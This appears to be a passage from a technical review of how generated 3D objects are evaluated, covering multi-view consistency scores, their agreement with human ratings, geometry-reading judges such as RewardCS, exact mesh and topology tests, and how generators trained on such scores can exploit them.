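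*MVGBench* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2025) tests models that generate many views of an object from one input picture. It divides the generated views into two groups, builds a separate splat model from each, and compares the two splat models' shapes, depths and renders. If the views are consistent with one another, the two splat models should be nearly identical. The method doesn't need a correct answer to compare with, which suits this task because many different backs could fit the same front.

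Xie and colleagues tested this consistency score on correct renders of known objects, not against human judgements. Its components varied by at most about 8 percent across sets of 16 to 20 views and different camera set-ups. They compared their measures of picture quality with human judgements. For example, the Fréchet inception distance matched people's ranking of methods 77 percent of the time when computed separately for each object, compared with 50 percent for the usual version.

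A high consistency score doesn't mean the pictures are good. Xie and colleagues point out that a set of blank white pictures would be perfectly consistent, a problem that *Carve3D* also had to prevent. A dog with a second face on the back of its head could also score well if both groups of pictures showed it. None of the 12 published models that Xie and colleagues tested came first on both consistency and picture quality.

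### When a reconstruction model supplies the scene

Paul, Kaushik and Yuille (2026), in *Can These Views Be One Scene?*, studied consistency scores that rely on a learned reconstruction model. A leading example, MEt3R, works in three steps:

1. A network called MASt3R reconstructs a 3D scene from a pair of pictures.
2. The reconstruction determines which points in one picture correspond to which points in the other.
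3. The score averages the differences between the image features at those points, over all pairs. A low average counts as consistent.

The first step is the weak point because MASt3R returns a scene for any input. If two pictures show unrelated places, it may still place them in one scene and match points between them. The third step then compares those false matches. The features describe what a patch looks like, not which physical point it shows, so grass in one garden can match grass in another.

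To test for this, Paul and colleagues built sets of 3 to 21 pictures from nine real scenes and corrupted them in known ways. They replaced one picture with a picture from another scene, replaced about 30 percent of them, or mixed all nine scenes at random. They also covered parts of the pictures with random noise or used only noise. The table shows how often, across seven set sizes, each score rated the corrupted sets as less consistent on average than the real ones.

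| Score | One foreign picture | 30% foreign | Random mixture | Noise patches | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEt3R | 14% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| MASt3R-W-IMQ | 57% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PRISM-MMD | 43% | 43% | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| TSED | 14% | 86% | 71% | 0% | 100% |

MASt3R-W-IMQ is the team's improved version of MEt3R. It compares the whole distribution of differences against zero instead of averaging them, which makes it more sensitive to a few bad matches. PRISM-MMD compares features from an image generator with those of a reference set. TSED matches distinctive points without a learned reconstruction and checks whether they fit the known camera positions.

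Changing the average fixed most of the problem with mixed scenes but not with pure noise. In the random mixtures, DUSt3R, a relative of MASt3R, marked 70 percent of the pairs from different scenes as overlapping, compared with 41 percent for VGGT and 26 percent for MASt3R. All three marked nearly every pair of pure-noise pictures as overlapping. VGGT built a cloud of 1.6 million points from six such pictures, and its clouds from noise were consistently canopy-shaped. Patches of noise have almost the same image features, so the measured differences were tiny and the score was excellent.

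A reconstruction model's confidence doesn't reliably fall when the input is noise or the same picture repeated. DUSt3R's confidence was higher on pure noise (2.91) than on real scenes (2.61). VGGT's confidence fell from 2.12 on real scenes to its minimum of 1.00 on noise, which gives some support to Wang, Lin and colleagues' use of it as a training reward. But VGGT's confidence was slightly higher when every picture in the set was the same (2.39) than on real scenes.

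MEt3R also rated repeated copies of one picture as more consistent than genuine views, at every set size. This matters for the Janus problem, where an object has the same face on every side. Pictures of such an object are nearly identical, and a judge that isn't given the camera positions could treat them as several pictures taken from one place.

All renders of a stored mesh show the same object, so a consistency score adds little. The score is more useful for models that generate sets of views and for splats whose colour changes with the viewing direction. Paul and colleagues also found false matches in a generated video, where both MASt3R and VGGT linked patches in neighbouring frames that had no visible overlap.

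### Letting the reconstruction fail

The remedy that Paul and colleagues propose is COLMAP, an older reconstruction program without learned assumptions about scenes. COLMAP matches distinctive points and rejects matches that don't fit the geometry of any pair of cameras. If too few remain, it leaves the picture out. Their main score, W-GPC, turns the result into a number:

W-GPC = average of (share of pixels with a depth × agreement between two depth estimates) × coverage / 360°

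The average covers the pictures for which COLMAP produces depth maps. Coverage is 360 degrees minus the widest gap between neighbouring cameras that COLMAP could place. If COLMAP finds depths for 60 percent of the pixels, the estimates have an agreement score of 0.8, and the cameras it placed cover half the circle, W-GPC is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24.

The evidence that W-GPC rejects corrupted sets is weak. In Paul and colleagues' tests on sets of 21 pictures, real sets averaged 0.0117 and sets with one foreign picture averaged 0.0108. That gap is much smaller than the spread between the real scenes. Pure noise and repeated pictures score 0 by convention, because COLMAP can't produce a meaningful reconstruction from them.

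### Comparing the scores with 959 human verdicts

The stronger evidence for W-GPC comes from a comparison with human judgments. Eight methods each received three, six or nine photographs of a real scene and produced a 50-frame video of a full orbit around it. Twenty-four of the scenes came from DL3DV and nine from Mip-NeRF360. Eleven participants, two of them experts, watched pairs of videos beside the input photographs and made 959 comparisons. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each score's ranking of the eight methods and the human ranking.

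| Score | DL3DV, 3 photos | DL3DV, 6 photos | DL3DV, 9 photos | Mip-NeRF360, 3 photos | Mip-NeRF360, 9 photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEt3R | −0.10 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| PRISM-MMD | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.24 | −0.19 | −0.33 |
| MASt3R-W-IMQ | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| W-GPC | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| W-GPC without coverage | −0.02 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Coverage alone | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

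With three input photographs, MEt3R's ranking was almost unrelated to the human one. On DL3DV, it put people's favourite method, DepthSplat, seventh out of eight. On Mip-NeRF360, PRISM-MMD's ranking was partly the reverse of the human one for all three numbers of input photographs. With only eight methods, though, a rank correlation (ρ) has to be above about 0.74 or below about −0.74 to be unlikely to arise by chance. The negative correlations are therefore better evidence of no agreement than of a real reversal.

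The last two rows show that most of W-GPC's success comes from coverage, meaning how far around the orbit COLMAP can place the cameras. Coverage alone predicts the human ranking almost as well as the full score does, while agreement between depth estimates predicts it much less well. This makes sense if people mainly notice when a video becomes badly inconsistent partway around the orbit, but it means the study provides little evidence about smaller geometric faults.

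The human ranking, too, reflects more than consistency. Participants voted separately on 3D consistency, realism and plausibility, and the last two together made up half the weight, so a video that won on consistency but lost on both of them counted as a draw. Plausibility overlaps with consistency because it meant that the new views and the input photographs seemed to show the same scene, but realism is a separate quality. Paul and colleagues also warn that sharp edges can sway people, that people can miss errors in the background, and that they struggle to rank several poor videos.

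### Rooms seen from inside and from above

Agreement also depends on whether the judge and the people see the scene from similar viewpoints. *Video Perception Models for 3D Scene Synthesis* (Huang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of judging furnished rooms that three methods generated from text. Earlier work usually scored one picture taken from above. The paper's FPVScore instead places a camera in the middle of the room, turns it in steps of 30 degrees, and gives the strip of pictures to a multimodal language model, which ranks the rooms and explains its ranking.

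| Judge | Pictures | Kendall's τ with people |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | One from above | 0.06 |
| VQAScore | One from above | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | One from above | 0.27 |
| GPT-4o | Several from inside | 0.39 |

If there were no ties, the change of viewpoint would have raised GPT-4o's pairwise agreement from about 64 to 70 percent. Huang and colleagues suggest that views from above hide details and are rare in such models' training images.

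However, the comparison changes the number of pictures as well as the viewpoint. The 30 raters watched a video from the centre of the room and looked at one picture from above, so FPVScore's pictures resembled most of what they saw. This similarity may partly explain a higher τ. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the judge one picture from inside, or several from above, and having some raters walk through the room in virtual reality.

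### The raters' view of the object

| Study | What the raters saw |
|---|---|
| Eval3D | Videos of the object, with a video of its surface normals alongside for the geometry ratings |
| Gen3DEval | Two 360-degree videos side by side |
| Consistency scores | The input photographs and two orbit videos |
| Generated rooms | A 360-degree video from the centre and one picture from above |
| OSIM | The input picture and a video of the object turning at one height |

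The OSIM score compares a generated object with a known original, using features from an object detector. In *Objectness Similarity*, Uchida, Togo and colleagues (2025) rendered reference pictures from 267 directions, including high and low ones, but their 23 raters saw each generated object rotate, always viewed from the same height. To measure how well the scores agreed with the raters, the team calculated every score using only pictures from that height, matching what the raters saw.

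OSIM's ranking of six generators correlated with the human ranking at ρ = 0.943, the value for two rankings that differ only by a swap of neighbours. This doesn't show whether OSIM or the raters would detect a torn underside. Uchida and colleagues also asked the raters to consider "suitability for real-world applications", which the raters had to judge from the same video.

A video of surface normals can show that slats are only painted on. But the normals are rendered from cameras outside the object too, so they can't show a void inside a seat. The interactive viewer in the user study for *Scaling Versatile 3D Assets Editing with a Million-Scale Dataset* could show an object's underside, though an ordinary viewer still shows only the outer surface.

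High agreement with such ratings therefore can't show that a score catches interior faults, and catching them can even lower a score's agreement. Suppose one judge matches the raters on 90 percent of pairs, and one object in five has a hidden void, regardless of how it looks. A second judge gives the same verdicts, except that it picks the other object whenever the first judge's choice has a void and the other doesn't. This happens in 16 percent of pairs, so its agreement with the raters drops to about 77 percent. If voids matter, the second judge is better, but it would rank lower when validated against the ratings.

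None of the five studies in the table had people handle, print, cut open or use an object. In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could print a few dozen generated stools, record which ones stand up and hold a weight, and check which scores predicted the result. They could also show raters a series of slices through each object, as in a medical scan, and compare those ratings with ratings based on a video.

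### Agreement under training pressure

A score that agrees with people on finished objects can become less reliable when a generator trains on it, because training favours objects that the score overrates. In a simple model, the score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed, and people judge the true quality perfectly. If the score agrees with people on 87 percent of pairs, as Eval3D does on attractiveness, then picking the highest-scoring of several objects improves true quality, on average, by about 85 percent of the improvement in score. At 69 percent agreement, as with Eval3D's structural measure, true quality improves by only about a third of the improvement in score.

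Training against a score can cause more errors than this model suggests, because it changes the objects and may produce errors that were absent from the validation set. HyperScore has been used as a training reward, and Dream Fields used CLIP to adjust its shapes. The papers on Gen3DEval, Eval3D, MVGBench, FPVScore and OSIM test those scores only on finished outputs, and Paul and colleagues do the same with MEt3R and W-GPC.

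Some of these scores are very similar to measures that have been used as rewards. Eval3D's geometric measure resembles the surface-normal reward in *Nabla-R2D3*, MVGBench's consistency score resembles the reward in *Carve3D*, and MEt3R resembles the depth-based reward for image editing. A generator trained on the newer scores might therefore learn similar ways to raise its score without producing better objects, such as shrinking the object or blurring the pictures.

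W-GPC would be slow to train on. COLMAP takes about five minutes per set of pictures on one graphics card, so scoring the 1,200 or more objects in a run like those in *OuroReward* would take at least 100 hours. W-GPC would probably also introduce its own bias, because COLMAP needs distinctive points to match and often fails on plain or shiny surfaces. A generator could therefore raise its score by covering a smooth white mug with busy patterns.

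## Can a judge that reads the geometry see what pictures leave out?

Most of the scores discussed so far are based on pictures. But a program can also read a stored 3D object's exact geometry directly. How much this adds depends on what a judge could never determine from pictures, however many cameras there are.

### What no outside picture can settle

A silhouette confines an object to a cone with its tip at the camera. The region where the cones from all cameras overlap is the visual hull, and silhouettes can't narrow the shape down any further. With cameras everywhere outside the object, an empty point is excluded from the hull only if some straight line through it misses the object. Such lines exist for the gap inside a mug's handle, but every line through the mug's hollow hits the wall or the floor. A mug and a solid cylinder with a handle therefore have the same silhouettes from every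 direction. *PostMesh* (Kwon, 2026) trains a mesh generator partly on a silhouette score, which it notes "sees nothing inside the outline".

Coloured pictures would show the mug's hollow, but colour can also imitate relief. In the hollow-face illusion, the inside of a mask looks like an ordinary face that bulges outwards. Lukoianov, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and colleagues (2024), in *Score Distillation via Reparametrized DDIM*, report the same fault in generated objects, where a concave hole in the surface looks convex when rendered. They penalise inward curves in a coarse, 8-by-8-pixel map of the surface normals during the first 40 percent of the optimisation, but their method still occasionally produces flat or concave "billboards". A hollow face also seems to turn towards a moving viewer, so it may look like a front from more angles than a real face would, and an image model biased towards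 fronts rewards that.

For a mesh with fixed paint, carefully comparing many pictures could expose most of these tricks, because painted and real relief shift differently as the camera moves. Comparing pictures can't expose them when colour varies with the viewing direction. For example, an opaque sphere around a chair could be coloured so that each point shows, in each direction, the colour that the chair would show along that line of sight. Every picture taken from outside the sphere would then show a chair.

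Outside pictures of an opaque object can't show its inside, whatever their format. A solid ball with a radius of 5 cm looks the same in every outside picture as an otherwise identical ball with a sealed cavity of radius 2.5 cm at its centre, although the second ball has an eighth less material. S(z) is therefore the same for both, whatever the judge, the number of cameras or the rule for combining scores.

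The two meshes are easy to tell apart by their Betti numbers, which count pieces, loops and enclosed voids. The surface of the solid ball is one sphere, so its Betti numbers are (1, 0, 1). The surface of the hollow ball is two spheres, one inside the other, with Betti numbers (2, 0, 2). The region inside the outer sphere counts as a void even where it contains material, because the count describes only the surface.

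Betti numbers can also fail to distinguish shapes. The surface of a hollow ball has the numbers (2, 0, 2), and so do the two separate spheres that are one of the test shapes in *Topology-Aware Differentiable Triangle-Soup Reconstruction via Persistent Homology* (Chongpermwattanapol, Damnernyut and Kanongchaiyos, 2026). A program can check for nesting by following a ray outwards from the smaller sphere and counting how often it crosses the other one. An odd count means the smaller sphere is inside. Alternatively, the program can compute the Betti numbers of the material instead of the surface, which are (1, 0, 0) for a solid ball, (1, 0, 1) for a hollow one and (2, 0, 0) for two separate solid balls.

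### What each further kind of evidence reveals

The table lists what each source of evidence could show about the four kinds of fault, but a judge that receives the evidence may still overlook a fault.

| Evidence | Unsampled-view fault | Interior fault | Cross-view fault | Masked geometry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth and normal maps from the same cameras | No | No | Only if the judge compares them | Yes |
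| Points from the whole surface | Large ones | Large ones | Extra parts | Large errors |
| Full mesh | Yes | Yes | Extra parts | Yes |
| Cross-sections | Where a slice crosses them | Yes, if the slices are close enough | Rarely | Where a slice crosses them |
| Exact tests | Tears and loose pieces | Cavities and loose lumps | No | Only with a known target |

None of the methods in these sources catches the fault in a splat chair whose backrest looks brown from the left and white from the right, because the chair's shape may be perfect. A program has to read the colour coefficients in the file to find that fault.

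### Depth and normal maps

A depth map records the distance from the camera to the surface at each pixel. When software computes depth and normal maps from the geometry, paint has no effect on them. (CodingDINO's depth reward lacks this protection, because a network estimates the depth from coloured pictures.) Kwon's reward measures:

depth error = average of |depth of the output − depth of the target|

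The average covers the pixels where the two silhouettes overlap. A chair with a sunken seat keeps its outline but gets a larger depth error. This works because Kwon's generator turns a detailed mesh into a simpler one, so the correct depth is known. A text-to-3D judge has no target, so it has to decide whether the depths look plausible or, as with the normal reward in *Nabla-R2D3*, whether the true normals fit the colours.

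Moore, Gong and Hodgkinson (2026), in *Sculpting NeRF Geometry*, compared what several learned judges could do with different inputs. Their generator, EG3D, makes radiance fields of human faces after learning only from photographs. It can produce masked geometry. In one example, the picture shows a pair of glasses, but the extracted surface has none. One of the researchers looked at batches of extracted surfaces and picked the best and the worst of each. The judges then had to predict these choices on 652 held-out pairs:

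| Input to the judge | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One depth map, from the front | 50% |
| 2,048 points derived from that depth map | 50–51% |
| Three depth maps, from the front and 60° to each side | 74% |
| Density values throughout the volume | 91% |

The points did no better than the single depth map because they contain nothing that the map doesn't. Missing information probably doesn't fully explain the chance-level results, though, because many of the defects are on the nose, where a frontal depth map should show them. The judges also used different networks, and the volume had a finer resolution than the depth maps.

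When Moore and colleagues trained EG3D on each judge's score, only the density judge improved the shapes. Seventeen people compared 40 faces before and after this training and preferred the new shape in 74.4 percent of their answers and the old one in 20.7 percent. The pictures got slightly worse, with FID rising from 4.09 to 6.66, but about half of that rise also occurred in a run without the reward.

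Faults at the back of the head can't change this judge's score, because its designers cropped the rear 40 percent of the volume and a quarter from each side to fit it into the memory of one graphics card. A separate penalty keeps the density close to that of the original generator, which should prevent new faults at the back but can't fix any that the original generator already produced.

### Points sampled from the surface

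Points taken from the stored surface, rather than from a depth map, can include surfaces that no camera reaches. In the hollow ball, the cavity wall makes up a fifth of the surface area, so about 1,000 of 5,000 evenly spread points would lie on it. The part check in AR3D-R1 reads points this way, but a question such as "are there four legs?" wouldn't test for a cavity.

Small faults fall between the sampled points. If a hole covers one ten-thousandth of a surface, a sample of 8,192 points loses less than one point to it on average. Points also don't record which parts of the surface connect, so a chair leg that touches the seat looks the same as one that stops just below it.

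Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues recover some of this missing information with persistent homology, which places a small ball around each point and grows all the balls at the same rate. As the balls overlap, loops and voids form and later fill in. Features that last a long time probably belong to the shape, and those that vanish quickly are probably accidents of sampling. They count a feature as real if it lasts longer than six times the typical spacing between neighbouring points.

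One test used three pairs of shapes. In each pair, one shape was correct and the other had a broken handle, a false bridge or a punctured void. Both shapes had the same Chamfer distance from the target, but the broken shape's persistence record was 35 to 40 times as far from the target's as the correct shape's was. By another common measure, based on the largest distances between the surfaces, the broken shape was closer to the target in two of the three pairs.

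The threshold can hide real features here too. One test object, a cooking pot, has exact Betti numbers of (1, 6, 1), meaning one connected piece, six loops and one void. All six loops were too small to count at any sampling density the researchers used, and the void became detectable only with 8,192 points.

### Training a judge on meshes

Unlike a set of points, a mesh records how the points connect. Zou and colleagues trained a judge called RewardCS to grade meshes without rendering them, and used it in a text-to-3D system called DreamCS. RewardCS takes a prompt and up to 16,384 triangles, divided into 256 patches. For each triangle it reads ten numbers, including area, angles and surface normal, but not colour.

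The training set, 3D-MeshPref, has more than 30,000 meshes. About two thirds come from collections of existing objects. The rest are unfinished shapes from the early stages of score distillation with DreamFusion and MVDream, which the judge will have to grade when it guides such a run. The labelling had three stages:

1. Llama-Mesh, a language model that reads meshes, graded each one from 0 to 5 on fit with the description, plausibility and completeness. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the results.
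2. People graded the meshes that scored above 2.0 again, because the language model tended to be too generous.
3. Meshes with a final score of at least 4.0 became "preferred", those with 3.5 or less became "dispreferred", and the researchers dropped the ones in between.

3D-MeshPref has no pairs of outputs for the same prompt, which reward models usually learn from. RewardCS instead learns to predict each mesh's score, while a second training term pushes the two groups apart. The encoder turns every mesh and its prompt into a list of numbers, so the preferred meshes form one cloud of points, with density p, and the dispreferred ones another, with density q. The second term raises the Cauchy–Schwarz divergence between them:

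D(p, q) = −log [ (∫ p q)² / (∫ p² × ∫ q²) ]

D is 0 when the clouds are identical and grows as they overlap less.

Zou and colleagues prove that, with enough data, D comes out the same whether or not the meshes are paired. The proof assumes that the prompts for preferred and dispreferred meshes come from the same distribution. This may not be true of 3D-MeshPref, where each mesh has its own description and its score determines its group. If simple objects tend to score higher, the judge can separate the groups by how simple the objects are. Some published examples fit this pattern. A rectangular table scored 4.88 and a plain cuboid 4.81, while a three-tier cart scored 0.24 and a sofa 0.51. Others don't, such as a simple footstool that scored 1.33.

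### DreamCS results

DreamCS converts the radiance field to a mesh at every step of score distillation, merges triangles until the mesh fits RewardCS, and adjusts the shape to raise the grade. It minimises:

score distillation loss − α × RewardCS grade

The weight α rises steadily from 10 to 20 over the run, so that the judge has less influence while the shape is still vague. The table compares RewardCS with two methods that learn preferences from pictures, Reward3D and DreamDPO. The last column shows the average plausibility rating, from 0 to 5, that 30 people gave to objects made with MVDream.

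| Added guidance | Janus rate, MVDream | Janus rate, DreamFusion | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 61% | 2.87 |
| Reward3D | 44% | 53% | 3.15 |
| DreamDPO | 43% | 50% | 3.19 |
| RewardCS | 30% | 41% | 3.72 |
| Reward3D and RewardCS | 28% | 39% | 3.51 |

The user study is better than most in one respect, because participants could turn the meshes and zoom in instead of watching a video. They didn't know which method had made each mesh. RewardCS also had the largest effect on the qualities it should affect most, raising the rating for plausibility by 0.85 but for fit with the prompt by only 0.31. The paper gives the study's number of prompts as 60 in one place and 30 in another.

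The Janus rates come from people judging objects generated from 60 prompts. With MVDream, the gap between RewardCS and the better picture-based method is about eight objects. The paper must have defined the fault broadly, since Fei and colleagues found no extra faces in 100 MVDream objects. A broad definition would also explain the paper's 43 percent rate for TRELLIS, which learned from 3D objects.

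Reading the mesh may not be the only reason for the improvement. RewardCS was also trained on thousands of unfinished shapes from DreamFusion and MVDream, the two methods in the table. When Zou and colleagues used it to fine-tune TRELLIS, the Janus rate fell from 43 to 35 percent, only four points lower than the 39 percent with Reward3D. A cleaner test would train two judges on the same objects and labels, one using meshes and the other using pictures.

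One of the paper's automatic measures deserves little weight. It is a second version of RewardCS, trained on different meshes, which the paper treats as an independent evaluator. The two versions have the same design and the same kind of labels, so they are likely to share some errors.

### Blind spots of a learned geometry judge

Too much guidance from RewardCS damages the object. In an illustrated test with MVDream, a constant guidance weight of 50 or 100 distorted the structure of a blue jay on a basket of macarons. The paper gives no RewardCS grades for the distorted birds, so readers can't tell whether the optimisation found shapes that the judge overrates, which would have high grades, or became unstable under the strong guidance, which would give low ones.

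A judge's training matters as much as its access to geometry. People rated the plausibility of MVDream's objects at 3.69 on average when RewardCS was trained with a weight of 1 on the separation term, 2.48 when it was trained without the term, and 2.06 when the weight was 10. MVDream without any reward got 2.87 in the main study. If the ratings are comparable, the judges trained without the term and with a weight of 10 made the objects worse, although all three judges read the same meshes.

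Simplifying the mesh can also hide faults from the judge. Zou and colleagues call the change from merging triangles negligible, and on average it is small. But their measure of larger deviations, which ignores the worst 5 percent of points, was 2.4 to 3.2 percent of the object's diagonal. For a chair with a one-metre diagonal, that is about 3 cm, thicker than many slats. A fault covering less than 5 percent of the surface could vanish without affecting the measure.

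The training meshes may also have flawed geometry. The researchers made them from point clouds with a program called MeshAnythingV2. *Mesh-Pro* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same program on other objects and found broken surfaces in 94 to 95 percent of its output. The filtering for 3D-MeshPref presumably removed the worst cases, but a judge trained on slightly broken surfaces might learn to accept them.

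The labels also have gaps. People didn't review the meshes that Llama-Mesh scored at 2.0 or below, so any sound mesh it scored that low stayed among the bad examples. In a check on 300 pairs, Llama-Mesh agreed with people 93.6 percent of the time. But people inspect a mesh from outside, so RewardCS wouldn't learn from the labels or this check that a sealed cavity is a fault, even though it receives the triangles of the cavity wall.

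These are good reasons to limit a learned judge's weight and to check its results by another method, but weaker reasons to go back to pictures. Judges that use pictures also depend on imperfect labels, and they lack the geometric information that pictures leave out.

### Cross-sections

A flat cut through the middle of the solid ball is a disc, while the same cut through the hollow ball is a ring. Slices make interior faults visible in an image, so an image judge could grade the slices after some training on what they should look like.

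Parallel slices can miss a round void if they are further apart than its diameter. If the void's diameter is 5 percent of the object's length, it takes about 20 slices to be sure of crossing it. Eight slices at a random offset have a 40 percent chance of crossing it.

The density volume that Moore and colleagues used is in effect a dense stack of slices. But in a radiance field, the values behind an opaque surface don't affect any picture, so training a generator on photographs doesn't correct errors in them. A judge would need labels that cover the interior to penalise those errors.

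### Exact tests

A program can check some properties of a mesh without a learned judge. In a closed triangle mesh, every edge belongs to exactly two triangles. An edge with only one triangle is on the rim of a hole, and an edge with three or more is non-manifold, which many modelling tools can't handle. To find loose pieces, the program starts from one triangle, collects every triangle it can reach across shared edges, and repeats this with whatever is left. It finds self-intersections by checking whether any two triangles cut through each other.

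Counting also gives the Betti numbers of a closed surface, through Euler's formula:

pieces − loops + voids = vertices − edges + triangles

A cube with each face cut into two triangles has 8 vertices, 18 edges and 12 triangles, so its Euler characteristic is 8 − 18 + 12 = 2. This number also equals pieces minus loops plus voids. A closed surface has as many voids as pieces, so the cube's surface has one piece, no loops and one void, the same as a ball's. Each hole through an object adds two loops to its surface. A chair's backrest with six gaps between the slats therefore has 12 loops, while a flat board with painted slats has none. Counting loops catches this kind of masked geometry, but only when someone has specified how many gaps there should be.

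The torn underside of the chair from the first section would show up as a chain of edges that each belong to only one triangle, even without a camera near the floor. The test also identifies the triangles involved, whereas a single grade for the whole object doesn't show where the fault is. *Mesh-RFT* (2025) uses such local information in training. With one preference for the whole mesh, 0.23 percent of edges were on the rim of a hole. Applying preferences to particular regions lowered this to 0.15 percent.

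Good objects can fail these tests. A leaf or a curtain may be a single open sheet, and artists often push a cushion into a sofa frame without joining the two surfaces. The cooking pot mentioned above is an artist's model that looked fine, but its file contained nine overlapping open shells and 232 non-manifold edges. Real designs have many parts, so Kwon penalises only pieces that are tiny or stray. A cavity may also be deliberate, because hollow prints need less material.

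### Passing the test with the wrong object

Zhai, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn in *ConCAD* that a generator rewarded only for producing a valid solid can end up making simple cubes. A cube is closed, has one piece and doesn't intersect itself. Their generator writes programs for mechanical parts, and a program for a simple cube nearly always runs without errors. They didn't measure whether this happens.

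A generator can also evade these tests in subtler ways. If it gives a torn sheet some thickness, the tear becomes a hole with walls, and every edge again belongs to two triangles. The object is now watertight, but its underside still has a hole. Only the loop count would change. A floating lump can pass the test for loose pieces if a thread joins it to the rest. An exact test can't misjudge the property it measures, but it doesn't constrain anything else the generator does.

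Kwon, for example, found that the generator learned to leave triangles out when the reward had no term for their number. The final reward therefore includes a target number, and penalises an object with twice that many triangles as much as one with half.

The usual remedy is to check validity and also compare the result with the correct shape. *Rethinking Human Intent-to-CAD* (2026) rewards a program for matching structure and volume only if it produces a valid model. Zhai and colleagues add a third component, which compares the program with the original designer's and checks for relations such as symmetry, because two parts can fill nearly the same volume and still follow different designs. After supervised training, the overlap with the correct part was 0.717. Reinforcement learning on validity and overlap lowered it to 0.700, and adding the program check raised it to 0.734. Both methods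 need the correct part during training, but a prompt such as "a wooden chair" has no single correct solid to compare with.

### Do generators trained on mesh tests make sounder meshes?

The clearest success is *PostMesh*, where Kwon's reward combines silhouettes and depth with checks for stray pieces, needle-like triangles and irregular layout. Samples that have unusually many flipped triangles or lie unusually far from the target surface automatically count as bad examples. After training, the share of the surface with defects, such as holes, self-intersections and stray fragments, fell from 20.6 to 12.1 percent. Non-manifold edges fell from 11.0 to 4.8 percent, although no term in the reward counts them. This is some evidence that training improved the meshes beyond what the reward measures.

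*Mesh-Pro* reports less encouraging results. Its reward is zero if a mesh strays too far from the target or if a ray test finds even one bad triangle. Otherwise the reward depends on how neatly the mesh's four-sided faces line up. Zhou and colleagues found that training raised the share of four-sided faces from 55 to 81 percent but lowered the share of broken meshes only from 24 to 22 percent. When they used an older way of encoding meshes as text, the same training raised the share of broken meshes from 38 to 46 percent.

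The strict cut-off may be part of the reason. A mesh with one bad triangle scores zero, just like a mesh with a thousand, so the generator gets no reward for repairing most of the damage. The test did have some effect, since many more meshes were broken when the researchers removed it. Like a camera, though, it can't find a fault in a sealed interior if each ray comes from outside and stops at the first surface it meets.

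Chongpermwattanapol and colleagues trained on topology itself. Betti numbers are whole numbers, so a small change to a shape usually leaves them the same and gives an optimiser no gradient. The researchers instead measured the difference between how long each loop and void lasts in the growing-balls procedure and how long it should last, because this difference changes smoothly with the shape. On eight meshes from outside their own test set, this cut the average error about 1.5-fold for loops and 4.9-fold for voids. It had no advantage for the number of separate pieces, where pushing nearby points apart worked just as well. The method reconstructs an object from pictures and must be given the right topology. A text-to-3D system would first have to infer from the word "mug" that the object should have one handle and no sealed cavity.

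### Testing what the object does

A physics simulator can judge an object by its behaviour, which can reveal faults that hardly show in a picture, such as a slightly short foot that makes a stool tip over. *DSO* (2025) addresses this problem in TRELLIS, which often generates objects that fall over even when the input picture shows a stable one. A simulator labels the generated objects by stability, and training makes the generator more likely to produce stable ones. This needs no examples of correct 3D objects. After training, the generator's objects stood up more often, both in simulation and as 3D prints.

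The interior affects the result of such a test. If the cavity in the hollow ball is 2 cm off centre, the centre of mass moves about 3 mm the other way, and the ball rolls until the cavity is on top, while the solid ball stays where it is. A simulator can predict this only if it accounts for the cavity. If it treats every object as solid, the two balls will behave identically in the simulation, just as they look identical to a camera. *DensiCrafter* (2025), which makes hollow objects that stand on their own, recomputes the centre of mass and the resistance to rotation for the hollowed shape before each simulation.

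A generator can pass a stability test in unhelpful ways too. It could put every object on a wide, flat base, which would keep a statue of a dancer upright but make it look wrong. Staying upright is also weak evidence of strength. A chair with paper-thin legs may stay upright in a simulator that treats objects as rigid but break when someone sits on it, so a reward for usable chairs would need to simulate the load.
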